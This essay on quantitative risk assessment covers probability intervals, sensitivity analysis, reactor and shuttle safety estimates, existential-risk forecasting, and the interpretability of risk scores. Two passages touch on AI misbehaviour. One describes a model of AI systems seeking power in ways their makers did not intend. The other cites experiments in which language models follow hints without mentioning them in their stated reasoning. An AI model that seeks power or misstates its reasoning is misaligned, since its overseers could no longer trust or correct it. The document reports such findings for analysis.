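Without such records, possibility theory, which Zadeh built on fuzzy sets, uses the membership degrees directly as degrees of possibility. Walley says these degrees need a clear interpretation and suggests treating them as upper probabilities. In this example, the upper probability of the milder corrosion would be 0.25, far below the 0.75 that the records support. So the word alone is a poor guide to the pipe's condition when information about other pipes exists.

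Zadeh's point about vague language still holds, but it does not justify using fuzzy scores as accident probabilities. A risk assessment can use membership degrees to interpret an inspector's report and then use a probability, or a range of probabilities, for the burst.

### Acting on a wide interval

A range is easy to act on if every value in it leads to the same choice. Suppose replacing a pipe costs $10,000 and prevents a burst that would cost $200,000. Replacement is worth the money on average if the probability of a burst is above 0.05. An operator with a range of 0.06 to 0.3 should replace the pipe, and one with a range of 0.001 to 0.02 should leave it. With a range of 0.01 to 0.4, the better choice is unclear because the probability could be above or below 0.05.

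The operator can then look for more evidence. Given only an estimate of 0.04, the operator might leave the pipe alone, but a range from 0.01 to 0.4 lets them see that an inspection could reverse that decision. Walley also sees this kind of indecision as a reason to make the underlying judgements more precise. If there is no time for either, the operator can act on the upper end of the range for safety or choose a reversible measure, such as lowering the pressure. An automated assessment needs a rule for these cases before it is used, for example to send them to a person.

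A regulator who always acted on the upper end, the plausibility, would have to treat every unfamiliar hazard as urgent, because any hazard that nobody has studied has a plausibility near 1. Lohn expects that high plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy on AI. That policy may be right, but the figures would come mostly from missing evidence and would not help anyone decide which of several unfamiliar dangers to address first.

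Ranges of probabilities are also hard to score. A range of 0 to 1 can never be wrong, so the score must also reward narrow ranges, as Cooke's classical model does. Lohn acknowledges that belief and plausibility could turn out less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. Lohn's main reason for using them is better communication, but the brief does not test whether policymakers understand a belief of 0.001 and a plausibility of 0.997 better than a probability of 0.25.

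## How assumptions decide the result, and the chance that the model is wrong

An analyst can use a range to show uncertainty about a pump's failure rate, but calculating the risk from that range still requires assumptions. If the model leaves out a fault that two pumps share, the true risk may lie outside the calculated range, even if the analyst chose the inputs carefully.

### What every assessment assumes

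An analyst has to decide which scenarios to include, and leaving one out in effect gives it a probability of zero. The analyst also has to decide whether to treat events as independent, such as the failures of the two pumps in the earlier cooling system example.

Past cases help only if they resemble the new one. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 examined two American reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump cut-off, which many of the others lacked, that reduced the calculated probability of a core melt after a failed emergency shutdown by a factor of ten. If experts answer in words, someone also has to convert the words into numbers. For one rating, the choice of defuzzification rule, which reduces a fuzzy value to a single number, was enough to change the probability twentyfold.

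Every assessment also holds some conditions fixed. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed estimates of threats to humanity in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. They generally take these estimates to assume "business as usual", meaning that people will keep reducing each risk about as much as they do now. They suspect this assumption overstates most future risks because it ignores new safeguards, though economic development could also make global systems more fragile.

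### Writing an assumption down

"The pumps are independent" is too vague for a reviewer to check. A usable record has the claim, the grounds for it, the effect on the result if it is false, and the person who checks it. For the cooling system, it might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | If one pump has failed, the other still has only a 0.01 chance of failing |
| Grounds | Different companies made the pumps, and separate crews maintain them |
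| Effect if false | If that chance is really 0.1, the chance of losing cooling rises from 0.0011 to 0.0020 |
| Checked by | An engineer outside the assessment team, from purchase and maintenance records, once a year |

Analysts are most likely to leave out the third entry, which helps a reviewer with limited time decide what to check first.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), who reviewed the reactor study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, complained about the lack of such records. They found it hard to tell which figures were measurements, which were opinions and which came from a model, and they could barely follow a single calculation through the study. They accepted the use of expert opinion, since the study could not have reached any result without it, but wanted the study team to label it and state its limits.

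### Changing one assumption, then several

An analyst fills in the third entry by recalculating the result with a different input, which is called sensitivity analysis. The simplest kind changes one input at a time. Raising each pump's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.03 increases the chance of losing cooling from 0.0011 to 0.0019. If each pump's failure probability stays at 0.01 but the second pump has a 0.1 chance of failing if the first fails, the result is 0.0020.

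If both assumptions are wrong, the correct figure is 0.03 × 0.1 for the pumps plus 0.001 for the power supply, or 0.0040. Adding the two increases gives only 0.0028 because it ignores that the two errors multiply. A joint sensitivity analysis reveals this by changing several inputs together. Analysts usually draw the inputs at random many times, as in SaferAI's method, and look at which inputs were unusual in the worst runs. The draws have to reflect any links between the inputs. Bad maintenance could make each pump less reliable and also give both the same fault, so drawing the two inputs independently would make the worst combination look too rare.

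Both kinds of analysis leave the structure of the model alone. Lewis and colleagues recommended varying the method of calculation as well, and the reactor study shows why. Its team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter the reactor. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, the probability for all three would be $10^{-12}$. If one in every 100 single failures involved all three, it would be $10^{-6}$. The team treated these as a lower and an upper bound and took their geometric mean:

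$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

The ordinary average of the same two bounds is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They thought it better to report only bounds when the data are this poor, and they considered the lower bound here too low to be useful even as a bound.

### The chance that the argument is unsound

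Sensitivity analysis cannot allow for a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the report's own argument is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the probability a decision-maker needs is:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

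Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and the risk would be one in 10,000 if it did. The total is:

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-7}$$

This total is a hundred times the model's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Lowering the model's estimate further would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ for a disaster at a particle collider.

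Correcting for the chance that the model is wrong matters much less for ordinary risks. If a surgical model puts a patient's risk of death at 2 percent, and there is the same one-in-1,000 chance that the model is flawed and the true risk is 10 percent, the overall risk is 2.008 percent.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating, which was a failure of theory. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues write the chance that all three parts hold as:

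$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

where $T$ means that the theory is adequate, $M$ that the model is, and $C$ that the calculations are correct.

### Where the last two numbers come from

Some evidence about how often arguments fail comes from outside risk assessment. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. Physicists writing a safety report may be more careful, but an error rate of one in a billion would be hard to believe.

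One collider safety analysis put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year, using about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent. The wider safety case was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, and nobody would be around to notice if it had not. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years.

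Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original bound. The case supports the claim that expert arguments often contain flaws, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

This makes the risk given a flaw the hardest number to set, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. In the worked case, raising it from one in a million to one in 100 raises the total risk from two in a billion to one in 100,000. It is also linked to the chance of a flaw, because both depend on what counts as a flaw. Counting every misprint makes flaws common but mostly harmless, while counting only errors that could hide a disaster makes them rarer but much more dangerous. An analyst who took the frequency from the first definition and the danger from the second would greatly exaggerate the risk.

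The formula is more useful for working backwards from an acceptable risk to the probabilities it requires. For the Large Hadron Collider, where the feared disaster would have killed 6.5 billion people, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. The chance that the safety argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, then had to be below $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. Even if the chance of a flaw was only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 percent. Anyone who called the experiment safe enough by that standard needed a reason to believe the risk was that low, and the safety report alone did not provide one.

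If an estimate of 50 percent contains an unnoticed error, the true risk could just as easily be lower as higher. But an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room below it, so the true risk could be much higher than estimated but only slightly lower. Some critics object that this argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out.

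Analysts can reduce the chance that a flaw undermines their conclusion by supporting it with several independent arguments. A later safety analysis gave three reasons not to fear black holes from the collider, each of which applied if the previous ones failed. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of being unsound, and those chances were independent, the chance that all three were unsound would be one in a billion. But arguments by the same physicists can share a mistake.

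### The reactor study and its reviewers

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study in October 1975, it said in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. It put the annual chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant at one in five billion.

Three years later, Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small. They found that the study dealt poorly with common-cause failures, which probably lowered its estimates, and gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which raised them.

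A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 illustrated both problems. It disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, and the study had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents. The staff improvised and shut the reactor down safely.

The study then calculated how close the plant had come to a core melt. The last four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours, and a much earlier failure would have been more dangerous. The study assumed that the valves failed at random, with an average life of five and a half hours, and got a 63 percent chance of an earlier failure. In fact, the valves stopped because their shared air supply ran out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have about a 15 percent chance of going 500 on the next. Varying the average life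 in a sensitivity analysis would not have exposed the mistake, which was to treat the failure as random.

In response to the review, the NRC (1979) said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable. Its staff could still use the figures to compare designs if they considered the criticisms, but not as the main basis for a decision. This distinction was sensible because an error that affects two designs equally may not change which one is safer. The comparison can still be wrong if the error affects only one design, as a missing fire scenario could.

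The nuclear industry disputed parts of the review. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high, but that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The finding about error bars supported the review's main criticism, although the paper was defending the study. Lewis and colleagues approved of fault trees and event trees and wanted the NRC to use them more.

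### The shuttle estimates

NASA had very different estimates of the space shuttle's safety and made little attempt to reconcile them. In 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman compared them in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, for the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

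The estimates for the main engines alone were just as far apart:

| Source | Chance of mission failure from the engines |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The disagreement was partly about which past cases counted as similar. A range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets were unmanned. They wrote that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", which assumed the safety that the estimate was supposed to measure.

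Feynman also used the engines' own record to make a rough estimate of the risk from problems nobody had found yet. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 times in the first half and only three in the second. He therefore considered it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the risk at about 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

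NASA managers treated earlier flights as proof of safety even when those flights had shown problems. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals of the booster rockets, in one case to a depth of a third of the seal's radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. NASA modeled the erosion by fitting a curve to data, and some of the measurements were twice what the curve predicted.

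The shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

### Estimating human extinction

Engineers could compare the shuttle with other rockets, but human extinction has never happened, and nobody could check a forecast of it afterwards. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources and found that 45 percent, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to specific data, models or arguments.

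They build on an earlier comparison by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, who described several ways for an expert to estimate the risk of human extinction. The expert can reflect on everything they know, or divide the risk into separate threats, estimate each and combine them. They can also imagine many possible futures and judge what share end in extinction. In evidential reasoning, the expert rates how strongly each piece of evidence supports each outcome. For example, they might judge that human adaptability gives 30 percent support to surviving the next 1,000 years and 10 percent to extinction. The remaining 60 percent is uncommitted, much like the gap between belief and plausibility.

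Tonn and Stiefel wanted a panel of experts to see the results of all the methods before giving a final judgement. Beard and colleagues worry that this would make the methods' perspectives too alike. Beard and colleagues also rated each method for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility and usefulness, and every method scored low on at least one. The methods that did best overall, such as Bayesian networks and structured elicitation, were also among the hardest to carry out.

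People who use the same clear calculation can still get very different results. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza. The model multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that containment fails. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive version of an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Readers set six probabilities, such as the chance that people will be able to build AI systems that can plan strategically, and the chance that such systems will seek power in ways their makers did not intend. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the program multiplies them, and moderate disagreement about each step can produce a large disagreement about the result. A reader who gives every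 step 70 percent gets a 12 percent risk of catastrophe, while one who gives every step 50 percent gets 1.6 percent.

The median risk estimate from a group of expert reviewers was 9.15 percent. A curve fitted to their answers implies that about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17 percent. Readers can also give weight to broader arguments that do not follow Carlsmith's six steps. Moving the sliders helps show where two people disagree, but it cannot show who is right or test whether the six steps were the right ones to choose. Some reviewers were reluctant to accept those steps at all.

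In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. These forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI.

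### Whether policy should use such numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as car insurers do, or with a trusted theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They argue that forecasts of AI extinction have neither basis and are therefore guesses, and that governments owe people a stronger justification for restricting their freedom.

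Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions would not help show that their forecasts about AI risk are reliable. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart reliably with the Brier score. But their calculation assumes that the two forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, most of the random variation would cancel out, and a rough calculation suggests that about 80,000 questions would be enough, some 800 of them on events with a probability below 1 percent. That is still a lot, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

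The main reply is that governments have to choose anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that doing nothing also has consequences, and that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities from experts. It compares AI with the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

Deciding whether to fund a programme to prevent a disaster implies a judgement about the disaster's probability, even if nobody gives a number. Suppose a $1 billion programme would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The programme is worth the money on average if the disaster's probability is above 0.02 percent. A government that judges the programme by cost and benefit and turns it down is acting as if the probability were lower than that. This does not make any particular forecast reliable.

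Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Such policies are easier to defend, but requiring this would rule out any programme whose only benefit is to reduce the risk, even if the experts' 3 percent estimate were correct. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on their essay objects that if forecasts are too poor to support restrictions, they are also too poor to support confidence that restrictions would backfire.

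The accuracy an estimate needs depends on its use. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, note that setting priorities may require only a rough ranking of risks, while weighing costs against benefits requires actual probabilities. They also warn that policymakers tend to reduce a range to one number or dismiss a wide range as a sign of ignorance. One estimate of the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia ran from 0.001 to 7 percent, and Rowe and Beard argue that the high upper end is itself a reason to give the risk attention.

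For the $1 billion programme, the tournament's two medians lead to the same decision, since both are far above the break-even point of 0.02 percent. If the programme cost $100 billion, it would break even at 2 percent, so it would be worth funding only under the experts' median, not the superforecasters'.

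## What can be opened to inspection in a risk score

People can challenge a risk score only if they can see something of how it came about. Calls for "transparency" often leave open what they should be able to see. A score has at least four parts that its owner could disclose separately. For a score that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, they are:

| Part | Example | Who needs it most |
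|---|---|---|
| Inputs about this case | The age and past arrests on file | The person assessed, who can spot a wrong entry |
| Calculation | How much each past arrest adds | The reviewer, who needs to know what the score already counts |
| Assumptions and test results | Which past cases the developers used, and how often the score was wrong for each group | The auditor, who can check them against records |
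| Use | The score above which a prisoner stays in custody | The public, in whose name the decision is made |

Disclosing one part of a risk scoring system does not disclose the rest. A hospital could publish the whole formula for its surgical risk score without mentioning that its booking software removes every patient who scores above 8 percent.

### Readable models

The calculation is easiest to inspect if the model is simple enough to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a points table that a program learned from criminal records. A prisoner gets one point for at least two past arrests, another for at least five, one for any arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release. Being 40 or older takes a point away. The total gives the risk of arrest within three years:

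| Points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 24-year-old with three past arrests, none under a local ordinance, has 2 points and a risk of 73.1 percent. Anyone can redo the sum and see that it ignores the seriousness of the latest offence, and that the same person's risk would drop to 50 percent at age 25, which is a crude way to account for age. The table does not show whether the percentages are right, or why its designers chose to predict arrests, which depend on what the police do as well as on the prisoner's behaviour.

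COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 entries, while the points table needs three. If staff mistype 1 percent of entries at random, about 73 percent of COMPAS forms will contain an error, compared with 3 percent of points tables. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS did about as well as three rules that predicted arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and anyone with more than three past offences.

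When a model is secret or too complicated to understand, analysts can explain it afterwards, usually with a second model that approximates it. Rudin points out that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, since if it always matched the original model, the original would be unnecessary. An explanation can also match the scores while relying on different factors. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so race could have mattered in the formula even if COMPAS did not use it.

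### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP, a popular explanation method, divides the difference between a score and some baseline among the inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. With two inputs, the first one's share is:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(1) - v(\text{none})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(1,2) - v(2)\big]$$

Here $v(1)$ is the model's output when input 1 has its real value and input 2 has its baseline value, and so on. The formula averages the effect of adding input 1 first and the effect of adding it last.

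The earlier fuzzy system with four rules gave a pipe a 0.0485 yearly probability of a leak. If the baseline is a sound, recently inspected pipe with a probability of 0.005, adding the pipe's actual corrosion first raises the probability to 0.02375, an increase of 0.01875. Adding the long inspection gap first raises it to 0.014, and adding the corrosion then raises it by another 0.0345. Corrosion's share of the total increase is the average of its two increases, 0.027. The remaining 0.017 is the inspection gap's share.

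An engineer might instead compare the pipe with a typical one from an old network, which has lost 55 percent of its wall but was inspected within the last two years. Corrosion's share is then −0.004 and the inspection gap's is 0.026. Corrosion, previously the main cause of the risk, now slightly reduces it, although the pipe and the model are the same. Each answer is correct for its baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of data rarely offer a neutral baseline, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every method of this kind depends on such choices, so researchers should report them with the result.

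The shares are also a poor guide to how someone could change their score. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a score equal to $x_1 - x_2^2$ and a person whose $x_2$ is 4. The second input's share is −3 if other people's values are spread evenly between 2 and 5, and +12 if they are spread evenly between 2 and 8. In both cases, raising $x_2$ would lower this person's score.

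Some versions of the method give credit to inputs that the model never uses. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, imagine a removals company whose model recommends every man and no woman. Of the applicants, 10 percent are women who are poor lifters, 40 percent are men who are poor lifters and 50 percent are men who are good lifters. The average score is 0.9, so a man who lifts well scores 0.1 above average, and the method divides that 0.1 between the inputs. The original definition of SHAP gives 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting, because in these data anyone who lifts well is a man. The model would therefore appear to a regulator to give lifting ability as much weight as sex.

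KernelSHAP, a common variant, ignores such correlations when it fills in missing inputs, and correctly gives the whole 0.1 to sex. But this requires scoring women who are good lifters, and the data contain none. A model's output for combinations it has never seen may be meaningless. Unused inputs can also get credit with real data. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a diabetes progression model that ignored seven of its ten inputs, and the original definition still gave all seven some credit.

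When a model has many inputs, SHAP software has to sample combinations of them instead of trying every one. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same models' predictions five times, changing only the random sample of people used as the baseline. For a neural network trained on a large set of credit records, the most important input differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons between runs. On two much smaller datasets, the usual top input stayed first about 96 percent of the time. A bank that uses a single run to explain a rejection may therefore give the applicant a reason that another run would not produce.

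### Rudin's case and the accuracy gap

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. Explanations of unreadable models can be false, and a judge or doctor who cannot see what a score includes cannot sensibly adjust it for facts it leaves out. Readable models also help developers find bad data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent, but correcting problems that the readable models revealed improved it significantly.

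The usual argument for complex models is that they are sometimes more accurate, and a patient whose illness goes undetected gains nothing from a readable formula. The strength of this argument depends on how much more accurate they are. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten kinds of model to identify which of 442,067 Americans had ever had a heart attack. The best complex model scored 0.844 for discrimination. A readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and for some pairs of inputs, scored 0.843. Including a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan as inputs raised every model's score by about 0.05, roughly fifty times the difference between those two models. These inputs would not help to find undiagnosed patients, because they often follow a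 heart attack.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found a larger gap between complex and readable models. Across 13 datasets, complex models averaged 0.917, and a readable model that added up one curve per input scored 0.900. They then built a predictor only from the complex models' SHAP explanations, which scored 0.895. They conclude that a complex model with explanations works well, because users keep the extra accuracy and still learn nearly as much as they would from a readable model.

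But the explanations reproduced only about 80 percent of the variation in the complex models' outputs. Selbæk and Hammer say the complex models' remaining advantage comes from interactions between inputs, which explanations of this form cannot show. A user would therefore be relying on the part of the model that the explanation leaves out.

The simplest readable models can perform much worse than complex ones. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression came close to the best complex model on some datasets, but on one it scored 0.358 against 0.974 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. A decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932 on that dataset. A developer who compares a complex model only with logistic regression may therefore overestimate how much performance is lost by choosing a readable model.

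This evidence mostly supports Rudin for tables of meaningful inputs, such as age and blood pressure, but has little bearing on scans or free text, where readable models are harder to build. Rudin proposes banning complex models from some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists, or at least requiring their sellers to report how well readable models perform. The reporting requirement is easier to defend because it does not depend on an assumption about how much the two kinds of model differ in accuracy.

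### Whether fuzzy rules are readable

Developers often call fuzzy systems transparent because their rules are written in words. This description is fair for a small system. Zanineli and colleagues could see that the trained curves in their two-input system were centred near a molecule's two protons, as physics would suggest.

The shunting system at Hammersmith had 245 rules with overlapping grades. If each of its three inputs fell between two grades, eight rules applied at once. With five inputs, 32 rules would apply. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind. To find out why a slip scored 0.80, a reader would have to work through every rule that applied and defuzzify the result. Each rule made sense on its own, and nobody could have found the reversed scores by reading the rules.

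The words can also hide numbers. An engineer can understand the statement that a valve's chance of failure is "low" without knowing why the program turns it into 1 in 4,500, because that figure depends on Onisawa's constant and the choice of defuzzification rule, neither of which appears in the statement. Training can change what the words mean as well. To open a fuzzy system to inspection, its owner would have to publish the membership functions, the calculation for "and", the defuzzification rule, the source of every constant and a worked case that readers can reproduce.

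### What language models say about their reasoning

A language model can justify a risk estimate in fluent prose, but it generates the justification the same way it generates the estimate, without a record of how it reached the number. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) contrasts this with a points rule, using the example of a clinic deciding which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. A doctor using the rule can work out how a raised troponin level, a sign of heart damage, would change the result. If the doctor gives a chatbot the same fact, its advice and its reasons both change, but the doctor has no fixed weights to check them against.

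Researchers usually test a model's stated reasons by changing one fact in the question. The reasons count as faithful if they mention the fact when it changed the answer and omit it when it did not (*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models, none among the strongest now available, 150 questions from American medical licensing exams. They removed each clinical concept a model had cited and asked again. Only 23.3 percent of the removals changed the answer. The rate was 21 percent for correct answers and 40 percent for wrong ones.

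This probably makes the models look worse than they are. If three symptoms all point to the same disease, removing one should not change the diagnosis, even if the model used all three. A model that is guessing may also change its answer by chance, which would count as evidence that the removed concept mattered. Both effects would help explain why wrong answers did better on the test.

Other evidence is more favourable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted how another model would answer related questions. For the best models, seeing that model's explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, so the explanations contained real information. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models followed a hint in the question without mentioning it, and others in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed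 it to solve the problem. A model may need written steps to multiply six probabilities, but probably not to call a risk "about 8 percent", so its reasons for the second answer deserve less trust. A reviewer can treat those reasons as suggestions and test them by changing the cited fact and asking several times.

### The costs of openness and what audit can replace

Publishing a calculation may help people game it. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should improve only when the risk falls. For example, a pipeline operator who inspects more often to get a better score also makes the pipe safer. This reply does not work for inputs that people report about themselves. If a questionnaire asks parents how much they drink, publishing the points for each answer gives them a reason to lie.

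Openness can also reveal private information about people in the training data. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that predicts from a weighted average of past outcomes, with accuracy within 0.2 percent of the original model's on 55 datasets. A doctor using such a model could see which past patients counted most towards an estimate, but showing those records to the new patient would breach the past patients' privacy.

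Companies object that publication would give away trade secrets. According to Rudin, people could understand COMPAS if its owner published it, and a firm that charges for each prediction could lose that income if customers could use a free points table instead. Secrecy also lets vendors make decisions that belong to others. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Accountability by Algorithm* (2026) describes technology firms whose proprietary models determine what counts as a human rights risk in a supply chain and how severe it is, which amounts to interpreting a legal duty.

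An outside auditor can do some of the checking without publication. The researchers who tested the Epic sepsis model needed only its scores and the patients' records to find that it missed most cases. An audit can also find faults that a readable formula does not make obvious. At a single threshold, Bin Tareaf and colleagues' readable model detected 89 percent of men's past heart attacks but 75 percent of women's, and a complex model had almost the same gap. Setting separate thresholds for men and women nearly closed the gap in both models. However, the share of flagged people who had actually had a heart attack then differed between the sexes by 7 percentage points, up from 3.8. An auditor can measure both gaps, but which one to reduce is a decision about how the score is used, and the public should be able to see that decision.

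Testing outputs has limits, as ProPublica's mistake about COMPAS suggests. An auditor needs confidential access to the calculation to establish which inputs a model uses, and can find leaked inputs like the chest scan only by knowing how the developers chose the training data. The owner can keep both from the public if the auditor is free to publish the findings. But the person being assessed has to be able to see the inputs about their own case, because an auditor who samples a few hundred files will probably never open the one with the mistyped arrest.

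## What human reviewers add and where they fail

Inspecting a risk score is useful only if someone can act on the findings. In many high-stakes settings, that person is a reviewer, who can change or reject the system's output. Reviewers correct some errors but also overturn some correct outputs, so adding a reviewer can make decisions better or worse.

### Forms of review

One form of review requires a person to approve every case before the organisation acts on it, which may leave little time for each. Another lets the system decide routine cases and send a person only those it flags, such as cases with scores close to a threshold. The unflagged cases are then automated assessments, even if the organisation describes the whole process as supervised.

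An organisation can also have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score, which gives it two separate opinions to compare. It can instead have an auditor check a sample of finished cases. The audit usually comes too late to help the people in the sample, but it can reveal a fault that affects many others. Small samples can easily miss rare faults. If 1 percent of outputs are wrong, an audit of 100 cases has a 37 percent chance of finding no errors.

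### When overriding the system helps

Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers and gets 100 out of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer checks every case and corrects half of the errors, which adds 50 right answers. If the reviewer also overturns 50 of the 900 correct answers, the gain disappears. Review therefore improves accuracy only if the reviewer wrongly overturns fewer than 50 in 900, or about 5.6 percent. The general condition is:

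$$f < \frac{c\,e}{1-e}$$

Here $e$ is the system's error rate, $c$ is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. If the system errs in 1 percent of cases and the reviewer still corrects half of the errors, the limit on $f$ falls to 5 in 990, or about 0.5 percent. A reviewer who wrongly overturns 2 percent of correct outputs would therefore improve the first system's results but worsen the second's.

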